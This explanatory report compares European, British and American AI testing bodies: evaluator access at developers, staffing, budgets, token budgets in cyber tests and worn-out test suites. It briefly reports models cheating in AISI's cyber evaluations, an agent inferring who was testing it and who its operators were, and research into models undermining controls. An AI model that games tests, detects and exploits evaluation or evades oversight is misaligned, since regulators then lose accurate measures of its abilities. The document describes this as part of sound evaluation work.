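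Anthropic began giving a METR team such access in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it lets outsiders examine the material and report their conclusions. The team has company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). According to 春夏冬's Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026), the six members can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. That is close to the parity Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend.

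On 5 November METR published its findings on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, a question that no chatbot test could settle. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind them.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors, each with a limited brief:

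- Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. Within that run it sets its own priorities.
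- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests of alignment, with raw chains of thought from a handful of models, at least one of them internal only.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment but uses OpenAI's devices and computing. Transluce calls the arrangement "not comparable" to employee-level access. The two organizations have agreed that they intend to follow the pilot with a deeper assessment in early 2027.

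In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which might well deter employees from raising worries about management. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge. The terms that Transluce and Apollo have published make that conclusion hard to dispute.

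Part of the difficulty is that nobody has agreed what "employee-like" access means. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see. The AI Office hopes to make progress at an online workshop in January 2027. It has asked experts whether access should extend to training data, internal logs, incident records and advance notice of new training methods, and whether evaluations should run continuously, periodically or for a fixed term. It also asked how evaluators could widen the scope partway through an evaluation, and who would resolve a dispute about that.

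The office could probably order a similar arrangement by appointing outside evaluators as its experts and demanding employee-level access for them. A permanent presence would be harder to justify, because the office must state a purpose for each demand.

### Deep access by permission or thin access by right

Supporters of voluntary access can point to the monitoring flaw it revealed at Anthropic. A regulator with only the right to send prompts to a finished product would not have found it. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating developer shared its most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought, and private information about how it used and monitored AI. Staff who want to help can also point out problems that an outsider would not think to ask about. Von Arx values interviews for this reason: "They tell you what you're missing." A company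 responding to an order is more likely to provide only what the order lists.

Gyges (2026) replies in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has no authority over the company that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges was writing in September, before the METR team's access began, but the October announcement gave the team no legal right to stay. The access a company permits can also exclude what testers most need. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident, but they could not query the model involved or get direct access to the relevant infrastructure data.

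The voluntary approach also rewards developers that refuse access. Charnock, Williams and colleagues point out that a developer that lets outsiders test its models risks embarrassment and legal trouble, while one that refuses is shielded from both. A regulator relying on voluntary access would therefore know least about the developers that have problems to hide.

The evidence favours deep access, and Article 2 lets the Commission demand much of it, though not conversations with staff, if a developer won't give it voluntarily. It is probably best to work by agreement day to day and use an order only if that fails. The testing body should record exactly which tools, versions and speeds it uses, so that if the developer withdraws them, officials can copy the list into an order the same afternoon.

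A testing body should ask for the least access it needs to answer its question, whichever route it uses. More access takes longer to negotiate and secure, and is harder to defend if the developer objects.

| Purpose of the test | Minimum access | What goes wrong with less |
|---|---|---|
| See whether the public product resists misuse | Customer account with a high request limit and permission to attack the safeguards | The developer may close the account, or the testers may get too few attempts |
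| Measure what the model could do if its safeguards failed | Version with safeguards removed | Refusals hide the model's knowledge |
| Tell inability from holding back | The same version, with raw chains of thought | A wrong answer looks the same in both cases |
| Find out whether retraining would bring out a suppressed ability | Weights, or retraining on the developer's machines | The ability stays hidden from ordinary prompts |
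| Catch dangerous behaviour before release | Internal models and training checkpoints | The test comes after staff have already been using the model |
| Check whether the developer can detect misbehaving agents | Live monitoring systems, logs and the staff who run them | Testers have to trust the developer's description |
| Investigate an incident | The model involved, its full transcripts, infrastructure data and staff | Testers can't reproduce what happened |

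## Counting the people who can test

Testing bodies usually publish their total staff, which also includes lawyers, press officers and people who manage grants. To find out how many could start work on a new model next week, take the total on a given date and subtract:

1. Policy, legal and administrative staff. A regulator can't work without them, but they don't build or run tests.
2. Vacancies. A post in a budget or a job advertisement adds nothing until someone fills it.
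3. Technical staff with other duties, such as long-term research or writing standards. If people divide their time, count the fraction that goes to testing.

The remaining number is still only an upper limit on the people available for any one test, because a hacking specialist can't stand in for a virologist. It therefore helps to count separately for each area of risk.

### The European AI Office

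Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams at the end of July, according to a Commission official. Of these, 34 worked in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. The European Commission lists administrative assistants, lawyers, policy specialists and economists among the office's staff, as well as technology specialists. Counting only the compliance and safety teams gives 72 people, since the other four teams have other jobs, such as promoting robotics. The total falls to 38 if the compliance team is also excluded, though that team may include a few people who can test models.

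In mid-2026 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told a member of the European Parliament that the safety team had over 40 staff, most of them with technical backgrounds, "particularly in cybersecurity" (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). "Most" of 38 means at least 20 people, all already in post. But the Commission's technology specialists also investigate possible breaches, follow the market and deal with companies. If testing takes half their time, the office has the equivalent of 10 to 19 full-time testers. The half is an assumption, and anyone checking the office should ask for the real figure.

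Other counts of the safety unit differ slightly. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026) put it at 36 people two days before Soares's article, and Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, cites a September New York Times report of about 40. The choice of whom to count makes a much bigger difference. Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI told Soares that only about 35 people worked on enforcement, so in the same week someone could describe the office as having 35 people or 145.

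Reports of new staff also need careful reading. On 31 July, ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the EU was expanding the office with 38 more people "who will begin monitoring AI companies". Soares describes the same 38 posts as a proposal that depended on the 2027 budget. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), a recruitment call from July, lists about 40 contract posts during 2027. These are for lawyers, operations staff and paralegals as well as technologists, and the Commission reserved the right to postpone or cancel the hiring. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* also gives 2027 as the date. Parliament approved the budget in late November, according to The Brussels Times' *EU boosts 2027 budget to €211.5b, with key research, energy focus* (2026), but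 a count for December 2026 should exclude these posts because they are planned for 2027.

### AISI and the American centre

The AI Security Institute (AISI) said in August 2025 that it employed around 250 people, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer's autumn 2025 article *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. AISI now gives its technical staff as "100+", without a date. That figure may predate the July 2026 decision to move AISI to the Cabinet Office, because its website still places it in the science department.

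AISI's technical staff presumably include people who never test a new model, because the institute also researches solutions, such as ways to keep a misaligned system under control. If half of their work is testing, AISI has the equivalent of about 50 testers. Researchers who study safeguards can probably help attack them at short notice, so AISI could put more than 50 people on an urgent test if it postponed research.

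Figures for the American centre are harder to find. In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that AISI had more than three times the centre's staff. If AISI still had about 250 people, the centre had no more than 83. If the centre had the same share of technical staff as AISI, about 30 of those 83 would be technical, equivalent to 15 full-time testers if half their work is testing. But the share could easily be higher, since Transformer says many people think the centre has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. The centre's staff also manage the agreements with developers and are supposed to coordinate federal agencies on AI risks.

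In a group that small, one person can matter a great deal. Transformer identified Paul Christiano, who used to lead model alignment at OpenAI, as the centre's head of AI safety. By September he had joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, according to *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026). That would presumably rule him out of testing OpenAI's models, whether or not he kept his government post.

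| | European AI Office | AISI | American centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total staff | 145 (July 2026) | About 250 (August 2025) | At most about 83 (inferred for July 2026) |
| Technical staff | 20 to 38 in the safety unit (inferred for July 2026) | About 90 (August 2025), later more than 100 (undated) | Perhaps 30 (AISI's share applied) |
| Full-time testers, if testing takes half of technical time | 10 to 19 | About 50 | Perhaps 15 |
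| What the figures leave out | Any testers in the compliance unit | The split between testing and research | The centre's own headcount |

The numbers in the bottom row are too rough to rank the European and American bodies against each other. AISI's lead is probably real, because it would still be ahead under any reasonable change to the assumptions.

### The skills a team needs and which ones it can borrow

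The Commission's recruitment call describes ten kinds of technology specialist. Some of them, such as auditors and forecasters, are useful to a regulator but wouldn't run a test. A team that does run tests needs roughly these skills:

| Skill | Work in an evaluation | Where to borrow it |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | Getting the model to perform at its best, and retraining it where access allows | Hard to borrow |
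| Software engineering | Building test environments and keeping them running | Hard to borrow |
| Statistics and experiment design | Deciding how many attempts or participants a result needs | Statistical offices, health agencies |
| Cyber attack | Designing realistic targets and judging how serious a break-in is | Cyber and intelligence agencies |
| Biology and chemistry | Writing questions and spotting a protocol that would fail | Health agencies, defence laboratories |
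| Nuclear and radiological science | Judging whether an answer would help someone build a weapon | Energy and defence ministries |
| Social science | Running trials of how well models manipulate people | Universities, health agencies |
| Computing and security | Running large models and protecting weights from theft | Cyber agencies, for advice |

Britain already shares some of this expertise. AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and AISI's interim director, Adam Beaumont, was chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, supports the Commission department that contains the AI Office. The American centre could draw on the Department of Energy's national security resources.

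Borrowing experts works best when their knowledge changes slowly. A virologist can help write a set of questions in March and score the answers in October without knowing much about language models. The machine-learning staff can't work intermittently like this, because they have to know the test software well enough to repair it at night and may get only a few days with a model before its release.

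Borrowed experts may also be unavailable when the testing body needs them. If a new model can break into company networks, the cyber agency will want its best people to find and fix the weaknesses the model can exploit. An agreement between the agencies should therefore name the experts, the number of days they will be lent and how much notice they need. Without one, both agencies may count the same expert as their own.

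### Why hiring is hard

AISI could probably hire a Canadian engineer who builds model tests at a London nonprofit, but the Commission could not. AISI can take nearly all nationalities for many technical roles, while the Commission's staff must be EU citizens.

A German engineer with the same skills could apply to the European Commission if she also spoke a second EU language well enough for the job. The deadline was 8 September 2026, and applications went into a database. If a suitable post opens in 2027, the Commission may invite her to a multiple-choice test, an interview or both. She would start on a one-year contract, which the Commission can extend. After six years in total the contract would end, even if she were by then one of the Commission's most experienced testers.

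The AI Office pays technical staff far less than the leading developers do. Its 2025 vacancies offered salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, with little tax to pay, according to Transformer. Technical staff at the leading developers can easily earn more than $1 million a year. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that the Commission's rigid pay scales leave it little room to attract people from the private sector.

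The Commission also feels pressure to balance its staff among the 27 member states. Baneth thought this was probably an implicit political wish and not a formal requirement. But the European Commission's *Legal Officer* (2026), a vacancy notice for the AI Office, refers to a list of under-represented member states, so it has at least some official form. Balance is reasonable for an institution that serves the whole EU, but it is harder to achieve in a field where few Europeans have the right skills and many who do have moved to the United States or London.

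Even senior posts took a long time to fill. The safety unit had no permanent head from the office's creation in June 2024 until December 2025 (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024. The European Commission announced the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, 20 months later, in August 2026 (European Commission, 2026, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that some candidates had taken other jobs while they waited.

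The British government designed AISI to avoid much of this. Ian Hogarth, its chair, compares it to a start-up inside government. AISI can pay more than the civil service normally does, and it has recruited senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two AI Office staff moved to AISI in 2025, although the AI Office had earlier hired one of AISI's researchers.

Higher pay and open nationality rules can't explain the whole difference. AISI also started a year earlier, had more money and sits in a city with many AI researchers. It has no law to enforce, so it can give more of its posts to scientists. Pay and nationality rules are still among the few advantages another government could copy quickly, but they wouldn't get new staff through security clearance. The American centre runs some of its tests in classified settings, and recruits waiting for clearance don't add to its capacity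 for those tests.

### Outside experts as a substitute

The Commission can avoid some of its own hiring rules by using outsiders. Its scientific panel has 60 members, appointed for two years, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Up to a fifth can come from outside the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, so the Canadian engineer who can't join the staff could in principle join the panel. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) still calls for national balance, with between one and three panel members from each of those 30 countries, provided that qualified people apply.

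The panel cannot replace a team of testers. The Commission may assign a rapporteur and two contributors to a task, and pays them only for work that the AI Office has requested. The members cover a wide range of subjects, including technical auditing and the effects of AI on society, and advise national authorities as well as the AI Office. If each of the 60 gave ten days a year to model testing, the total would be 600 days, less than three full-time people would work. Most would probably be more useful reviewing test plans or spotting results that look wrong. A qualified alert needs the votes of at least half the panel plus one.

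Contractors can supply whole teams. The AI Office already uses external evaluators, who have had their own trouble getting access to some frontier models, according to The Next Web. A standing list of contractors saves time because the office can check their skills and conflicts of interest before it needs them. But listed contractors may be unavailable, because the same few organisations work for several governments and developers, and evaluators embedded at OpenAI can't work in Brussels at the same time.

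The pool of independent evaluators is small. In July 2026, the AI Office invited specialists to discuss standards for external evaluators and selected 20 organisations, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Other evaluators surely exist, and some of the 20 may be better at writing about evaluations than running them, since applicants could also qualify through their work on governance. Larger contractors such as Booz Allen also test AI systems for clients. Eric Syphard, its head of AI, told Curi that many existing evaluations measure only performance and omit, for example, how often a model creates software vulnerabilities.

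### Judging whether an expert is independent

During their two-year term, panel members may not work for an AI developer or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The article that contains this ban doesn't cover past jobs or contracts, so someone could meet its requirements days after leaving a developer. But members must declare any interest that might bias them, including relevant circumstances of close relatives, and the Commission publishes these declarations along with the members' CVs.

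When the Commission checks whether experts who run evaluations on its behalf have worked for AI developers, it looks back at least 12 months. If a firm's work for Google ended in January 2026, a 12-month check would find it in December 2026 but might miss it in February 2027. The Commission can look further back, and probably should for a large contract. Checking past work can't identify someone who hopes to work for a developer next year.

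OpenAI's embedded assessments will make these decisions harder, because the Commission will probably have to consider the four assessors' agreements with the company until at least late 2027. The outsiders who know the most about a developer's systems are increasingly those with the most ties to it.

Rules about personal ties are harder to write. METR has said it takes no funding from frontier developers, but Curi reports that critics have singled out people there as too close to the companies, partly because a lead investigator of the Hugging Face incident is married to Christiano. METR replied that Christiano joined the OpenAI board after the investigation ended. In September, an Anthropic employee left to work at METR. Evaluators get much of their expertise from hires like this, and banning everyone who has worked or has a friend in the industry would leave very few people who could do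 the work.

The AI Office is developing a system to score evaluators on their qualifications and their freedom from a developer's managerial, financial and operational influence. The European Commission intends it for evaluators that developers hire, and has said it does not cover the scientific panel or the experts the Commission appoints. Other testing bodies could also score skill and independence separately, because a high mark for one shouldn't make up for a low mark for the other.

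A workable rule would be to bar contractors from testing any developer that has recently paid them, and to publish their other ties. Someone on the testing body's staff should then check the test design and rerun part of the analysis. The headcount should include outside experts only after they pass the conflict checks, and only for the days they have promised under contract. A firm that guarantees 440 working days a year adds about two people.

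## What tests cost and what testing bodies have to spend

Running the model is usually a small part of the cost of a test, though it is the easiest part to quote. An evaluation has six main costs. A testing body pays some of them once for all the models it tests, and the others again for each new model.

| Cost | Paid once | Paid for every model |
|---|---|---|
| Building the test suite | Questions, simulated networks, scoring rules | Repairs and fresh tasks |
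| Running the model | Software that runs the test | Tokens, or computing time for an open-weight model |
| Human comparison groups | Timing skilled people on each task | New participants, if the test measures uplift |
| Expert marking | A marking guide, and checks on any automatic marker | Answers that software can't score |
| Secure facilities | Rooms, equipment, staff clearances | Little, though upkeep continues all year |
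| Analysis | Statistical methods and software | Reading transcripts, checking for cheating, writing the report |

Human comparison groups can cost more than anything else in the table. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that timing two specialists on each of 50 tasks, at 32 hours per task, would take at least 3,200 hours and easily cost $1 million, not including the cost of writing the tasks. Testers use these timings to judge how hard a task is, and can reuse them for every later model. Asking experts to estimate the times is cheaper. AISI timed people on more than a third of its narrow hacking tasks and used estimates for the rest. It acknowledges in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that these estimates could be too high or too low.

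An uplift trial that compares novices using a chatbot with novices who have only a search engine needs a new group of chatbot novices for each new model. The testing body might reuse the search-engine group's results, but only while the participants, tasks and search tools stay much the same.

Hacking tests are cheap to mark because software can check whether the model broke into the system, but a chemist has to read a protocol for making a nerve agent to spot the step that would fail. Testers can give some of the marking to another AI model. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) did this with medical answers. Experts should still check a sample of the AI's marks, particularly when the answers are dangerous.

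Analysis takes more work as agents' runs get longer. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so testers can't rely on a score until they check how the model got it. AISI has since released Transect, a free tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and decide which parts to read closely.

Secure facilities cost about the same whether a testing body examines two models a year or ten. Tests of capable agents need strong containment, because an agent that can break into a simulated network might also reach a real one.

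### How the computing budget changes the score

Testers usually cap the number of tokens a model may use on each attempt. In March 2026 AISI and Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, measured how much that cap matters. They tested frontier models from November 2025 and earlier on a selection of their private hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. No model can process that much text at once, so the testers' software condensed the earlier parts as the attempt went on.

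Recent models benefited from token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded that the models could not solve those tasks.

The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points for each of 4.6 doublings. If the pattern held, reaching 50% would take another 3.7 doublings, or about 650 million tokens an attempt. Each further gain of the same size takes more tokens than the last, and the pattern can't continue indefinitely because the success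 rate can't exceed 100%.

The March runs were still cheap, costing AISI about $10 on average and never more than $60 at the 50-million-token limit. Irregular paid up to $20 for most of its hard challenges and nearly $100 for a few. The total grows because a useful estimate needs many tasks and several attempts at each. AISI's later study used 71 hacking tasks with five attempts each, or 355 runs per model. At $10 a run, that is $3,550 per model, which any national testing body could afford.

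In June, McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at AISI, published that larger study, which covers up to 12 models and seven sets of tasks. On the 71 hacking tasks, all ten models tested were still improving when they reached 50 million tokens, so even this generous cap did not show their full ability. The software showed the models whether each attempt had worked, which probably raised their scores. That seems fair for a hacking test, because a real attacker usually knows whether a break-in succeeded.

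### Why a cheap test can understate risk

A low token cap cuts off the longest tasks first, and those tend to matter most for security. Taking over a company's network takes hundreds of steps, compared with a few for resetting a weak password, and a model may have to go back several times after a mistake. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in mid-2026, found that the number of tokens an agent needed grew roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. No model completed AISI's 32-step, 20-hour network attack with fewer than 30 million tokens.

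AISI also measured how the token budget affects time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, here 80%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. For the best models, the horizon on hacking tasks was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Across models released over the previous year, the upward trend in horizons was also about 60% steeper with the larger budget. A testing body that used only the smaller budget would therefore underestimate both how capable the models were and how quickly they were improving.

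An attacker doesn't have to respect the cap. A criminal group could give the same model 20 times as many tokens and get a very different result, and at the prices AISI paid in March, that would rarely cost more than a restaurant meal. A minister who hears "two hours" might wrongly conclude that the model can help only with minor break-ins.

Prices also vary widely between models. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, a 100-million-token attempt at AISI's 32-step attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese open-weight models. A dollar cap would give a cheap model far more attempts at a problem than an expensive one. A token cap makes the comparison fairer, but the dollar figure still matters for judging who could afford an attack.

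More computing doesn't help on every test. McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the budget on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on average. On a set of medical conversations, a budget several hundred times the usual one added only 0.3 points. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that, within cybersecurity, more money improved models' scores on an attack benchmark but made no meaningful difference on one about investigating attacks. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running the code it has written.

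*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, an earlier study published in January 2026, seems to conflict with AISI's findings even on hacking. In it, a much larger token budget barely improved one model's success on the attack benchmark Cybench, probably because weaker models waste the extra tokens. AISI describes the same pattern before November 2025, when many models got stuck early and a bigger budget mostly just raised the cost.

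AISI's cyber results are a poor guide to the right token budget for testing biology and chemistry, the two areas that worry governments most after hacking. A model planning a laboratory procedure can't run it to see whether it works, so it might gain less from extra tokens. A testing body has to check this for each area of risk. The simplest way is to score the model at several budgets and see whether the score is still rising at the largest one. If it is, the report should describe the score as a minimum.

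Tests with small token budgets are still useful for comparing models over time, and AISI continues to cap one series at 2.5 million tokens for this purpose. It found that without the cap, the newest models succeeded too often for it to calculate a time horizon. The capped series does not, however, measure the worst a model could do.

AISI is also looking for ways to spend less. Its tool optstop ends runs once an estimate is precise enough. AISI is working on forecasting the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones. These forecasts would need regular checking against full-length tests, because newer models have tended to gain more from large budgets than older ones did.

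### What the $168 test leaves out

On 1 December AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the median run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, took 15.4 hours and used 73.1 million tokens. The older GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. At the median price, the 12 runs with GPT-6.2 Astra would have cost about $2,000.

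The $168 covers only the use of the model. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design.

AISI hasn't given a cost for the five months, but its budget allows a rough estimate. It spends £66 million a year and has about 250 staff, which comes to £264,000 a head, including overheads. If five people worked on the network full time, the five months would have cost about £550,000, or roughly $715,000 at $1.30 to the pound. The number of people is a guess, but even with only one, building the test would have cost about 70 times as much as running it on GPT-6.2 Astra.

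The figure also omits the cost of the computers that hosted the simulated network. AISI had the model from 10 to 13 November, at most 96 hours, which was too short to do twelve runs with a median length of 15.4 hours one after another. AISI must therefore have done several runs at once, each presumably on its own copy of the network. A testing body with enough money for tokens but only one copy could have finished only about half the runs in that time.

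Testing bodies also have to spend time finding mistakes in their tests. Zorz reports that a wrongly configured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Somebody had to discover the error, work out how much it helped the models and explain it in the report. Errors like this become harder to avoid as test networks become more realistic.

A more realistic version would cost even more. Zero Energy had automatic protection but no security team watching for intruders. Having one person watch all 12 runs would take about 185 hours and cost about $55,000, at the roughly $300 an hour implied by the LessWrong estimate. Other people would be needed to keep watch while that person slept.

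Testing bodies should therefore be wary of using $168 to plan a budget, because it leaves out the cost of the network the model is tested on. A government that budgeted $2,000 for its next cyber evaluation could not pay for that network. The $168 figure is a good estimate of what the next run would cost with the same model and network, and it may also be close to what an attacker would pay for the model's help.

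### Why test suites wear out

The cost of building a test suite matters more when the suite is useful for only a short time. The best models could already complete the Zero Energy range the first time AISI used it. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer." AISI can still use it to distinguish weaker models from stronger ones, since the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, and to compare how quickly the stronger ones finish. But AISI can no longer use it to measure how much more capable the next frontier model is, because that model can't score above 100%.

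AISI's narrower hacking tasks were already near that point in May. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. The longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours, so AISI couldn't tell from the suite whether the model could complete a 40-hour task. AISI also had few human timings for those six tasks, which made its estimates of the best models' abilities even less certain.

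METR had the same trouble with software tasks. Most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less, and METR said in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that it had to build longer ones. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update on public models, that the capabilities relevant to AI research and development "are getting harder to measure".

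Part of the difficulty is that timing people on longer tasks takes longer, which is why the LessWrong estimate reached $1 million. Software also can't check the answers to some important work. For the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its own researchers scored them. METR staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Because models can still improve on tasks like these, the testing body spends less on replacing the suite, but it spends more on using it because skilled people have to mark the work every time.

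Public test suites can also become less useful over time because their tasks end up in training data. Private suites are safer, but the developer may see the tasks if they run on its servers, and a detailed report can make them public.

ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit software flaws, shows how much fresh material can matter. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% for the model. A commentary by the Italian company noze, also titled *GPT-6 Astra*, says the score was 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. Leakage might explain some of the gap, since older flaws have had longer to appear in training data, but the new flaws may also be harder to exploit. Either way, the rebuilt test leaves room to measure improvement. It will need rebuilding regularly, so its cost belongs in the yearly budget rather than with one-off purchases.

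Models that recognise a test cause a different problem. The suite may still produce a range of scores, but those scores may no longer predict how the models behave elsewhere. In April, AISI ran an open-source agent called OpenClaw inside a sealed test environment on its own research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of its research. A model that can work out who is testing it could behave differently in ordinary use, though the experiment doesn't show that this agent would have.

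Testers can make a test less recognisable by removing names and dates, filling the simulated computers with believable files and varying the set-up each time. Each change takes staff time, and the next model may detect a cue that the last one missed. New tasks alone won't solve this if they run in the same environment.

These forms of wear raise the cost per model considerably. At the guessed $715,000 for Zero Energy, a suite costs $71,500 per model if it stays useful for ten models and $357,500 if it lasts for two. A testing body should record when it built each suite, how close the best model's score is to the maximum, and who has seen the tasks. Without those records, it may not discover that a suite has worn out until it needs to test an important model.

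### The budgets of the three bodies

The British AI Security Institute has £66 million per financial year, or about $86 million at the same exchange rate. Congress appropriated $10 million for the American centre, and a loan brings that to about $15 million. The loan may not be repeated, so $10 million is the safer planning figure. A single $1 million set of human timings would use a tenth of that budget.

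The European AI Office's costs are harder to compare. It is part of a Commission department and its staff are on the Commission's payroll, so its costs are spread across larger budgets. If all 145 staff earned between $55,000 and $120,000, the range in its 2025 technical vacancies, their salaries would total between $8 million and $17 million a year. This is a rough minimum because it excludes computing, contractors and buildings.

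This money also pays for work other than testing. AISI funds outside research with more than £15 million in grants, but doesn't state the period they cover. If it spent £15 million on grants in a single year, £51 million would remain for everything else. The American centre and the AI Office also have duties besides testing.

None of the three figures separates testing from other spending, but a rough starting point is the assumption used for staff, that half of technical time goes to testing. Half of AISI's £51 million to £66 million would be about $33 million to $43 million. Half of the American centre's funding would be $5 million to $7.5 million. For the AI Office, 10 to 19 full-time testers would cost about $0.6 million to $2.3 million in pay.

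| | AISI | American centre | European AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly money | $86 million | $10 million, or about $15 million with the loan | $8 million to $17 million in pay alone (inferred) |
| Testing share (rough estimate) | $33 million to $43 million | $5 million to $7.5 million | $0.6 million to $2.3 million in pay alone |
| What the figures leave out | Priority use of public computing | Help from other agencies | Computing, contractors and buildings |

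The AI Office's figures are minimums, so the table can't show whether it is behind the American centre, or by how much. AISI's lead over the American centre is much more certain, because AISI would still be ahead even if it spent only a quarter of its money on testing and the American centre spent all of its own.

AISI also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing, which it lists separately from its annual funding. These machines can run open-weight models and support research. They can't run a closed model such as GPT-6.2 Astra unless the developer provides the weights, so AISI still needs money for tokens or free access from the developer. Adding the £1.5 billion to the £66 million AISI can spend in a year would be misleading, because the larger figure is the value of equipment it shares with other users.

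Choices like these explain why published comparisons of the British and American bodies can differ so much and still be accurate. AISI has 8.6 times as much money as the American body if the comparison uses the American appropriation, and 5.7 times as much if it includes the loan. Taking £15 million in grants out of AISI's total lowers the second ratio to 4.4. AISI has a little over three times as many staff. The results also depend on the exchange rate and the financial years used, since Britain's financial year starts in April and the American one in October.

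The staff ratio is lower partly because AISI spends more per person. That could reflect higher pay, more computing or more grants, and only some of those would help it test a model. The most useful measure for comparing testing capacity would be how much each body spends in the same 12 months on building test suites, running models and paying testers. A regulator could publish that figure without revealing anything about its tests.

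## Who decides whether findings are published

A testing body can have a legal right to test, good staff and enough money, and still be required to keep its findings confidential. What it can make public depends on three powers, and it may hold one without the others: the power to publish results, the power to disclose that a developer refused or limited access, and the power to do these things without prior approval from the developer or ministers.

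Unless testers can report that they were refused access, a reader who finds no report on a model can't tell whether they found nothing, never asked for access, or asked and didn't get it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri had to rely on press reports for their account of the 17 days that AISI spent without new models in September.

| Power | Questions that show who holds it |
|---|---|
| Publishing results | Does the law or agreement mention publication, or only testing? Has the body ever published a result that a domestic developer disputed? |
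| Publishing refusals and limits | May the body name a developer that refused, and list what it asked for? Are the terms of access themselves confidential? |
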